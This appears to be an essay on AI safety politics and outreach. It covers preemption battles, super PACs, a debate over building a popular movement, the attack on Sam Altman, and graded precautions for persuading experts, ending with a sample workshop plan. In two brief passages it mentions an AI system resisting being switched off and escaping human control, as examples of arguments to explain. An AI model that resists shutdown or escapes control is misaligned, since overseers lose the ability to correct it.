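In spring 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the proposal. In August investors and executives, including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The network has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million, according to Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI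 safety movement needs normies*.

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it, and of being mainly responsible for what he called a frenzy of state rules. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied the charge and said the company would prefer a uniform federal standard. Raji, whose reasons were very different, had made a similar complaint in 2023 that a licensing law would protect the leading companies from competition. This complaint fits SB 53 less well, because the law's main duties apply only to developers with yearly revenues above $500 million. Start-ups therefore avoid most of the costs that Anthropic must bear.

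SB 1047 may have contributed to this backlash by persuading some technology investors to act sooner, and several of the bill's opponents went on to fund the super PACs. But it was not the only cause. State legislators were by then writing AI bills on many subjects, including deepfakes, hiring and chatbots for children. In 2026 alone they introduced 1,346 in 48 states, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Companies facing that many bills would have wanted federal preemption (a national law that overrides the states) even if Wiener had never written his. The cryptocurrency industry had also shown in 2024 that a super PAC could frighten candidates.

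Leading the Future spent heavily against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a 2026 Democratic primary for Congress. Public First, a rival network on the safety side with support from Anthropic, backed him. Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, puts the spending in Bores's favour at $19 million in *The Flood*. Bores became much better known but lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. Leicht also reports that, because of such fights, congressional leaders are telling members to take no position on AI. If so, campaigners on both sides are making politicians less willing to discuss it.

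### An alliance that cannot bargain

The moratorium failed because people on both the left and the right opposed it, including child safety groups, labour unions and populists such as Steve Bannon. AI safety organisations joined them, and the alliance has held together against later attempts at preemption. Leicht complains that the alliance hurt the AI safety organisations in June 2026.

That month Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce and given more money to the government's centre for AI standards. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Somebody who cares only about catastrophic risk might accept that trade, but a union or a child safety group would lose state laws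 it values in return for rules on dangers that are not its concern.

Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has links to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that associated preemption with murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht thinks the bill would probably have failed anyway. He worries more that the next legislator who wants strict rules for advanced AI but disagrees with the alliance on copyright, privacy or preemption may keep quiet after seeing what happened to Trahan.

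Leicht admits to some bias because he liked the draft, and he calls each of the safety groups' choices reasonable on its own. They were betting that public concern would grow and that a later Congress would offer better terms. He also says the alliance can't easily change course, since most members joined to stop something and agree on little else. This is a form of lock-in. 80,000 Hours found it hard to drop a slogan, but changing course is harder for an alliance because its members would feel betrayed.

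Leicht's remedy is a wider range of safety organisations with different politics, some of which could have supported the draft while others fought it. This would make the field less united, and a legislator who hears three different opinions from three safety groups may conclude that people in the field don't know what they want. Leicht thinks this is true and worth admitting.

### The case against a popular movement

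After defeats like the veto, some campaigners concluded that private persuasion had failed and that they needed public pressure. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt to developing superintelligence. The activist group PauseAI was already organising protests, and one in Britain against Google DeepMind had made national news.

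Two weeks before the book came out, Leicht argued in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that such campaigns would do more harm than good. His first argument was that a large movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, but experts keep changing their minds about which rules would help. A movement built in 2023 around stopping at GPT-4's abilities would by 2025 have been defending a limit that many companies had passed. He compared this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind a single demand and could not transfer them to another cause afterwards.

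Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction from AI, so supporters of a campaign to reduce it would struggle to tell a useful compromise from a betrayal, and could easily drift towards neighbouring causes such as jobs, the environment or hostility to large companies.

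Leicht also feared losing existing support. He argues that senators voted down the moratorium because they believed the opposition was genuine. If safety funders had been organising that opposition, the industry could have called it astroturf, meaning a paid campaign presented as a popular one, and officials might have discounted even callers whom nobody had organised. He also thinks protesters' mistakes would damage the researchers who brief officials, since few people can tell safety groups apart. He knows of the research on radical flanks but doubts that moderates would benefit here, because the same donors might be funding both. He prefers narrow groups with a clear constituency, such as Encode, which speaks for young people.

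In May 2026 the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that Humans First, a political group that campaigns against the AI industry, had grown out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early funding from Open Philanthropy. The group had tried to unite left and right, but a pro-Trump organiser, Amy Kremer, parted ways with it, saying the two sides worked too differently. Leicht had predicted that such origins and funding would be exposed. He also predicted that the exposure would lead officials to dismiss unorganised voters too, but this is harder to check, and no poll of officials has tested it.

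### The attack on Sam Altman

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. His backpack reportedly contained a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reports that he had written online about existential risk from AI and had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. Police also arrested two people for shooting at the house within the next 48 hours, but they reportedly had no connection with him.

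PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in the field condemned the attack just as quickly. Many people outside the field did not, and some joked on social media about paying the suspect's bail. These comments come only from people who chose to post, so they don't show what most people thought.

A careful organisation may also have to answer for what its staff say. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips spread of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut them down. Unlike the centre, which could dismiss an employee,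 PauseAI had no power over a stranger who used its chat server, and could only say afterwards that it opposed what he was accused of doing.

### The case for including the public

Transformer draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the attack. It argues that the safety field erred by spending years talking to researchers, executives and officials while leaving everyone else out, and that lobbyists, populist politicians and a few radicalised individuals filled the gap. A broad movement, it says, would have given angry people meetings to attend and legislators to call.

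People in the field have made part of this criticism themselves. In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts about two years earlier, the main complaints were that the community was too insular and argued too theoretically. Daniel Filan remarked that if people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

Appeals about extinction alone have attracted few people. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, at which Soares spoke, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few work in the field. Alex McCoy of Humans First therefore wants campaigns to start with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He expects Congress to write AI laws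 whatever safety researchers do, and thinks only organised constituencies will have a say in them.

There is little evidence that a movement would prevent violence. Transformer compares AI safety with the climate movement, which grew enormously without a matching rise in danger to oil executives. But the suspect had already found an organised, nonviolent group, and if the allegations are true, this did not stop him. One case can't show whether such groups steer more people away from violence than towards it.

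McCoy's argument about power is stronger. The vote on the moratorium suggests that legislators respond to large and varied alliances, and Leicht agrees that public support decided it. What happened to the Great American AI Act supports Leicht's reply, since the same alliance could not accept a deal on safety alone. A movement that takes up many groups' concerns can block a bad law more easily than it can agree on a good one. Leicht also concedes that insiders explain themselves poorly to the public, and told Transformer that he had no solution.

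The book's effect is hard to separate from everything else that made people worry about AI. Its authors reached politicians they had not reached before, and in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices in Berkeley. But he was already campaigning against powerful technology companies, so he may have been looking for allies like them.

In July 2026 AI companies' own employees tried a different kind of public appeal, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It avoids several of the problems that Leicht describes. Opponents can't easily portray the employees as ignorant of systems they build, and the employees don't need a mass following, because their companies depend on them. But they are too few to threaten a senator with defeat. Because they may own shares, their warning is also open to the objection that critics made to the executives' 2023 statement,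 that it advertises how powerful the product is.

### After the November elections

Politicians were taking more interest in AI by the autumn. In September members of both parties wrote to House leaders asking for AI guardrails and described recent events as "warning shots", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). In November Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

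The safety groups that rejected the June draft can take this as a sign that they were right to wait. However, the poll question combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about electricity prices may have no view on whether an AI system could escape human control. Nobody can say how much of the concern came from campaigners either, because people had by then spent another year using AI products and reading about their failures.

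Legislators have also not agreed on what to do. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Two days after the election, Chamber of Progress, a coalition whose backers include technology companies, asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). If Congress takes up the idea, the alliance against preemption will have to decide whether any federal standard is strong enough to justify giving up some of the state laws it has been defending.

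## Precautions and the evidence for each

The Future of Life Institute would have needed an afternoon to email the researchers cited in its pause letter. Other precautions take months or require a group to give up a project it believes in, so the quality of the evidence for each one matters.

The table grades the main precautions by the evidence for them. "Tested" means researchers have compared people who received the precaution with people who did not. "Inferred" means experiments or surveys on a related question support the precaution. "Judgement" means the case for it comes from practitioners' experience and reasoning, sometimes supported by a formal model.

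| Hazard | Precaution | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Idea inoculation | Drop the weakest arguments | Tested, on other subjects |
| Idea inoculation | Try texts on the intended readers | Inferred |
| Idea inoculation | Teach the best objections | Inferred |
| Idea inoculation | Choose channels that carry the whole idea | Judgement |
| Reputational cost | Use speakers with standing in the audience's field | Inferred, with mixed results |
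| Reputational cost | Disclose funding | Judgement |
| Reputational cost | Match claims to evidence | Judgement |
| Duplication | Review the literature with an insider | Judgement |
| Duplication | Write jointly and credit earlier work | Judgement |
| Unilateralist's curse | Consult people who are likely to disagree | Judgement, with a formal model |
| Unilateralist's curse | Agree in advance who decides | Judgement, with a formal model |
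| Unilateralist's curse | Prefer reversible steps | Judgement |

### Carrying the whole idea

In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) compares the spread of effective altruism's ideas to the telephone game, in which children whisper a message along a line and it comes out garbled. Fidelity is how accurately an idea is passed on. Vaughan judges a channel by how many ideas it can carry, how much detail it allows, whether people in that setting are willing to change their minds, and whether the speaker gets enough feedback to correct misunderstandings. A political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while long conversations and conferences lasting several days do well.

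Vaughan's main example is earning to give. Philosophers had discussed it at length, including what would happen if somebody else took the same job. The press reduced it to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), where Vaughan worked, later shifted from mass media to books, podcasts and in-person meetings. CEA's *Models of Community Building* lists fidelity among five models that guide its work.

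The evidence for all this is an analogy and some bad headlines. Nobody seems to have tested how accurately lawyers can state the same idea a month after learning it from an article, a lecture or a conversation.

High fidelity also doesn't improve a poor argument, and a long conversation will only help the listener see its flaws. Obermaier and Koch found that adding clearly weak arguments to a strong one lowered support, so a speaker should cut them. The speaker can do this and still convey the whole idea, because a step in an argument is different from an additional argument. Someone explaining why an AI system might resist being switched off needs every step of that explanation, but can leave out a forecast about robot armies.

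Gates and Burns's survey suggests that insiders are poor judges of which arguments are weak, so a group should test its text on a few intended readers. It should ask them to explain the argument back and name its weakest step, rather than say whether they like it. If five readers all get stuck at the same step, the explanation probably fails there. The test takes a few hours and may require paying each reader.

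The Dutch inoculation experiment gives some support for teaching the best objections, but its students already held the beliefs it protected, so the benefit to newcomers is only an inference. A reading group can cover objections by asking each member to argue against the week's text. Some members will find the objections convincing and leave. That is a loss for the organiser, but it is better than recruiting people who leave when they first meet a critic.

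*Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong* accepts most of Vaughan's model but objects to using it as a reason to stay off social media. Its author has advised politicians on social media and trained more than 500 activists. The objection is that if an organisation says nothing there, other people will explain its ideas anyway, and readers will meet an "almost you" that is slightly or badly wrong. Something similar happened in Germany in 2022, when a person translating texts about longtermism searched for the word on German websites. The search turned up two newspaper articles that treated the idea as unrealistic and possibly dangerous, but no introduction by anyone who believed in it. A group can't choose which version of its ideas people meet first, but it should at least publish a short, accurate account that a sceptical reader can find.

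### Speakers, money and claims

The machine learning researchers wanted to hear from other AI researchers, and law professors may well prefer to hear from lawyers. A speaker from the audience's own field also knows which claims will sound silly. However, people who think they have resisted an expert's argument become surer of their own view, so a respected speaker does more good if she persuades the audience and more harm if she fails. The group should let the speaker attack the argument before asking her to present it. Few people have this standing, and those without tenure may be risking their careers.

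Organizers can easily disclose who is paying for an event, and any bill their group is campaigning for, in the invitation. Press coverage of Open Philanthropy's congressional fellowship included its silence about what it had spent, though full figures would not have satisfied critics who objected to the donor itself. Disclosure may keep some guests away, but they would probably be angrier if they learned about the money from a journalist.

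Matching claims to evidence means having every figure and citation checked against its source before publication, preferably by someone other than the writer. Such a check might have caught the Future of Life Institute's loose summary of its own poll on superintelligence. Careful claims attract less press coverage, and we don't know how much they improve credibility.

### Asking what a field already knows

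A safety group will get more useful help from a law professor by asking what lawyers call its idea and who has shown that it fails than by asking whether the proposal is any good. The professor will then give it a reading list instead of an opinion. A specialist can often answer in an hour but knows only part of a field. A tort scholar, for example, may never have studied the law that governs public agencies.

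Joint authorship keeps the specialist involved as the argument changes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper on incomplete contracts is a good example, but one paper isn't enough to show that co-authors usually prevent duplication. Working across two disciplines also takes longer. Co-authors should decide early who gets credit and where they will publish.

Crediting earlier work takes a few sentences. The group should credit people for the remedies they proposed as well as the problems they described, which the Future of Life Institute failed to do with the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Showing them the relevant passage before publication lets them object in private.

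### How much disagreement should stop a project

80,000 Hours advises people with a risky project to discuss it with informed people in the field, try to agree on its value, and drop it if "a significant minority" still expects significant harm. It sees little reason to stop a project just because others think it won't achieve much.

We can calculate how much this distinction matters for the same five groups, which are considering a workshop and make independent errors in their estimates. A group expects some harm if its estimate is below zero and serious harm if it is below −1. A workshop can be held only if at least one group wants to hold it.

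| Rule | A workshop worth −1 goes ahead | A workshop worth +1 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may act | 58% | under 0.1% |
| Stop if two of five expect serious harm | 15% | 0.5% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Stop if two of five expect any harm | 0.3% | 18% |
| Stop if one of five expects any harm | under 0.1% | 58% |

Under these assumptions, the advice prevents about three quarters of the harmful workshops that would otherwise happen and hardly any of the good ones. But if the organisers treat mild doubts as objections, they lose nearly one good workshop in five. A majority vote stops more of the harmful ones, but everyone has to answer. Because shared errors weaken all these rules, the group should also ask at least one member of the intended audience.

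Busy people are more likely to reply to a one-page summary than to a long plan. The group should ask them what harm the project could do and how it would happen, because a reply such as "I have concerns" is impossible to weigh. 80,000 Hours also suggests giving more weight to people who have judged similar projects well in the past. Before making any arrangements, the organisers should agree who will decide whether to go ahead. Otherwise the person keenest on the project gets to interpret the replies, which recreates the unilateralist's curse.

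A campaign to change national policy needs far more precaution than a small student event, which needs little. Where possible, a group should start with steps it can undo, such as holding a seminar for six people before a conference for sixty, or circulating a draft before publishing it. 80,000 Hours names media campaigns and fast hiring as especially hard to reverse. Even a seminar may leave a lasting first impression, but only on six people.

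### The advice against hasty translation

Effective altruists have already argued at length about holding back from outreach. In 2018 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who had spent a year researching effective altruism in China, published *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism*. He argued that early mistakes would be hard to undo, that translation was difficult, that the English texts were out of date, and that mass outreach oversimplified the ideas. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, for example, implied great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and could be mistaken for a political ideology. One translation of "existential risk" closely resembled the name of a computer game.

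Todd recommended starting by talking to a few people who had the right expertise. Once a community had about 100 members, it could test written material on them, and it should publish only after that. He thought people should wait longest with the most distant cultures and political systems, and guessed that French was relatively safe.

Replies to Todd's post gave evidence on both sides. Someone from the Effective Altruism Foundation, which worked in Germany and Switzerland, agreed with him. They said the foundation's early mistakes had helped convince people that the movement was only about donating, and that many newspaper articles quoted the philosopher Peter Singer's views on infanticide. A Czech organiser who had gone ahead without waiting thought that waiting might not be worth it, because volunteers lose motivation or find other things to do. Todd answered that the Czech group had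 begun with native speakers who already knew the ideas, which was close to what he was recommending.

Another person who replied applied the warning to new professions, arguing that policymakers have already heard that they should use evidence, so effective altruists who simply tell them to do so have nothing to offer. The same person thought the movement should expect to learn from the people it approached.

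Todd later wrote that he might have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures, and that he had become more favourable to expansion. In 2022 Open Philanthropy began looking for people to translate online material. In its *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program*, it shares Todd's concern about quality and politically sensitive countries but sees no reason to keep delaying translation into languages such as French, Spanish and Japanese. The programme made about 40 grants, worth roughly $950,000, before it stopped funding part-time translators in November 2023 because its staff lacked the time to manage them. Open Philanthropy's translation grants totalled about $1.77 million by April 2025, according to its *Funding for effective altruism related translation projects*.

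These figures measure spending, so they can't show who was right. One of Todd's worries came true on a small scale. 80,000 Hours' *Translations of our content* still offers Spanish readers two chapters from the 2017 edition of its career guide and an article on why and how to earn to give, with a warning that translations may be out of date.

A commenter on *Question about contacting EAs in China* says that Todd's caution delayed most translation efforts in China "for many years". *Working on global priorities and outreach in China* reports that Chinese editions of two books on AI and existential risk, *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*, eventually appeared, but it still advises against broad outreach.

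A student who founded a small fellowship at NYU Shanghai in September 2022 used methods much like Todd's, with weekly discussions and careful advice from others. *Retrospective case study of community building landscape* reports that in the fellowship's last semester, nine of the 12 participants attended every meeting and one began seriously considering a career in AI safety. The founder then paused the fellowship indefinitely. Organisers kept leaving to study abroad, and the committee that approves student clubs had worried about foreign influence. The founder's precautions kept the group small and well informed but could not ensure that the university would welcome it.

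*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* describes online forums used mostly by expatriates and people outside China, who write in English and repeat Western ideas. If that is accurate, waiting had not produced the capable local community that Todd wanted, though Chinese politics might have prevented one anyway.

The episode also shows a weakness of deferring to others. If most translators held back because of one experienced person's post, his judgement replaced all of theirs, and any mistake in it affected everyone. Consulting several people who have all read the same warning does not provide independent opinions. Researchers could still learn from the delay by comparing newspaper coverage of effective altruism in languages that got translations early with coverage in similar languages that got them late.

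### The price of restraint

Consultation favours people who already know whom to consult. The Czech organiser pointed out that attending a conference in Oxford, where people make such contacts, would have cost more than a month's disposable income on an academic salary alone. Established organisations may also be wary of a newcomer whose project competes with theirs. Advisers have a reason to say no, because people may blame them for a workshop that goes badly but will never hear about a good one they prevented. To help with this, the group can ask for objections within two weeks and take silence as permission.

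Private consultation can also look like concealment. *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of ‘Doing Good’* (2023) analyses the divide between effective altruism's public face and its core as deliberate vagueness. The NYU Shanghai fellowship left "effective altruism" out of its advertising. That was understandable in China, but a law professor who discovered the same omission in an invitation might reasonably feel tricked. Groups can keep their advisers' comments private while being open about who they are, who pays them and what they want.

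Some effective altruists think caution has already held the movement back too much. *Making Effective Altruism Enormous* argues that the movement is at least a thousand times too small and has suffered from thinking on too small a scale. Even CEA, which did much to promote the fidelity model, has returned to growth. *CEA is growing again* reports that the organisation exceeded its targets by a wide margin in the first year of its new strategy, but concedes that growth carries risks. Exceeding those targets shows that CEA can attract people, but it doesn't show how CEA's growth affects the opinions of those who stay away.

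Waiting does more harm if transformative AI is close. A three-month delay uses up 1 per cent of the remaining time if transformative AI is twenty-five years away, but an eighth of it if it is two years away. People learn to run good workshops partly by running mediocre ones, so a group that waits until it is ready may never be ready. 80,000 Hours recommends working in an area for one to three years before leading a high-stakes project, with an exception for emergencies such as COVID-19. That advice is almost impossible to follow for anyone who expects transformative AI within two years.

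Short timelines are a good reason to drop the slowest precautions, but they also leave less time to repair a bad impression, so they don't justify dropping the quick ones. Within a week, a group can ask an insider what to read, cut its worst argument and disclose its funding.

### Recruits without jobs

Outreach can disappoint the people it persuades. Some people who finished introductory AI safety courses around 2023 felt they had been misleadingly promised that a series of courses would eventually make them researchers. They then struggled to get into the next, more selective programmes. An organiser who spoke to them says that a couple of them lost interest in the field, and that people who took such courses more recently describe the same problem.

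These are anecdotes, but the thousands of applications for LawAI's fellowships show that competition for places is fierce. Nobody has counted how many people gave up other plans for AI safety and then found no position.

A recruit adds decades of work to the field, as the usual argument for field-building assumes, only if someone pays for that work. If a person spends a year on courses and then finds no job, she has lost the year, the field has gained little, and her friends will hear that she found nothing. Recruiters can reply that employers benefit from having more applicants to choose from, and that fast-growing funding may create more jobs. Betting on those jobs is reasonable, but applicants bear most of the risk and should know their odds of finding work before they commit.

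A programme can inform prospective applicants by publishing how many people applied, how many it accepted, and what everyone who finished was doing a year later, including those who found no work in the field. Horizon already publishes the share of its alumni who moved into policy and government jobs. These figures will discourage some capable people, and no study shows how many. The organiser who heard the complaints also thinks that anyone recruiting researchers should first spend six months doing research. Most programmes could not require this, but they could hire a few people who had tried and failed to get a research job.

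### A workshop from start to finish

Law professors already have jobs, so a safety group can avoid this problem by suggesting work that fits their current careers. For example, a group with a proposal on liability for AI disasters might invite twenty of them to a one-day workshop. These numbers are sensible guesses, not research findings.

Four months ahead, the group pays a tort scholar to co-organise. She recognises the proposal as strict liability and raises the standard objections, including that no company can pay more than it owns. The group drops its talk on the idea, which it had thought was new. Instead, it writes a short paper with her on what courts could do when damage exceeds a company's assets, crediting the earlier work on that question.

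The group also sends a one-page plan to five people: an organiser at another safety group, an AI ethics researcher, a junior law academic, a former official and a law professor who thinks the danger is exaggerated. The group asks them whether they have considered anything similar and what harm the workshop could do. If two expect serious harm and can explain how it would happen, the group will cancel. The tort scholar decides whether their objections meet that test, because the group's director wants the workshop too much to judge fairly.

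Two months before the workshop, six local law academics attend a two-hour trial run. They explain the argument back to the speaker and name its weakest step, and he rewrites or cuts whatever most of them found weak. Before and after the session, someone from outside the group privately asks each academic how willing they would be to attend another event on the subject. If two or more become less willing, the group revises the session and tries it on six new people. If two or more of those people also become less willing, the group cancels the workshop and publishes only the paper.

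The invitation names the funder, mentions the liability bill the group supports, and promises not to ask anyone to sign anything. If forty professors accept, the group draws lots for the twenty places and offers the other twenty a place next term. All forty answer a few questions beforehand about their views, since people are bad at remembering their earlier opinions.

The tort scholar opens the workshop. The speaker goes through each step of the argument, and the sceptical professor gets equal time to respond. When somebody asks how an AI system could escape human control, the speaker describes what researchers have observed and where the evidence stops, without referring to films. The last session covers questions that participants could study in their current posts, and the group makes no promises about jobs or grants.

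Three months later, the group offers all forty professors another careful paper on the subject and counts how many ask for it. One workshop would provide only weak evidence. Suppose ten of the twenty professors on the waiting list ask for the paper, but only six of the twenty who attended. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. If ten such workshops found 100 requests from the waiting lists and 60 from attendees, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. Groups that run similar events should therefore agree to ask the same questions and combine their results.

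A group in a hurry could fit most of this into five or six weeks by running only one trial and skipping the lottery, but it would lose its best chance of finding out whether the workshop did any harm. The tort scholar's advice is worth keeping in any version because it takes little effort to get and could change the whole event.

The group also needs to decide in advance what would make it end the workshops for good. It should end them if the combined results show that professors who attended ask for the paper less often than those still waiting. If both sets of professors ask equally often and the workshops have led to no new research, the workshops have probably done no harm, but the money would be better spent on writing more papers.
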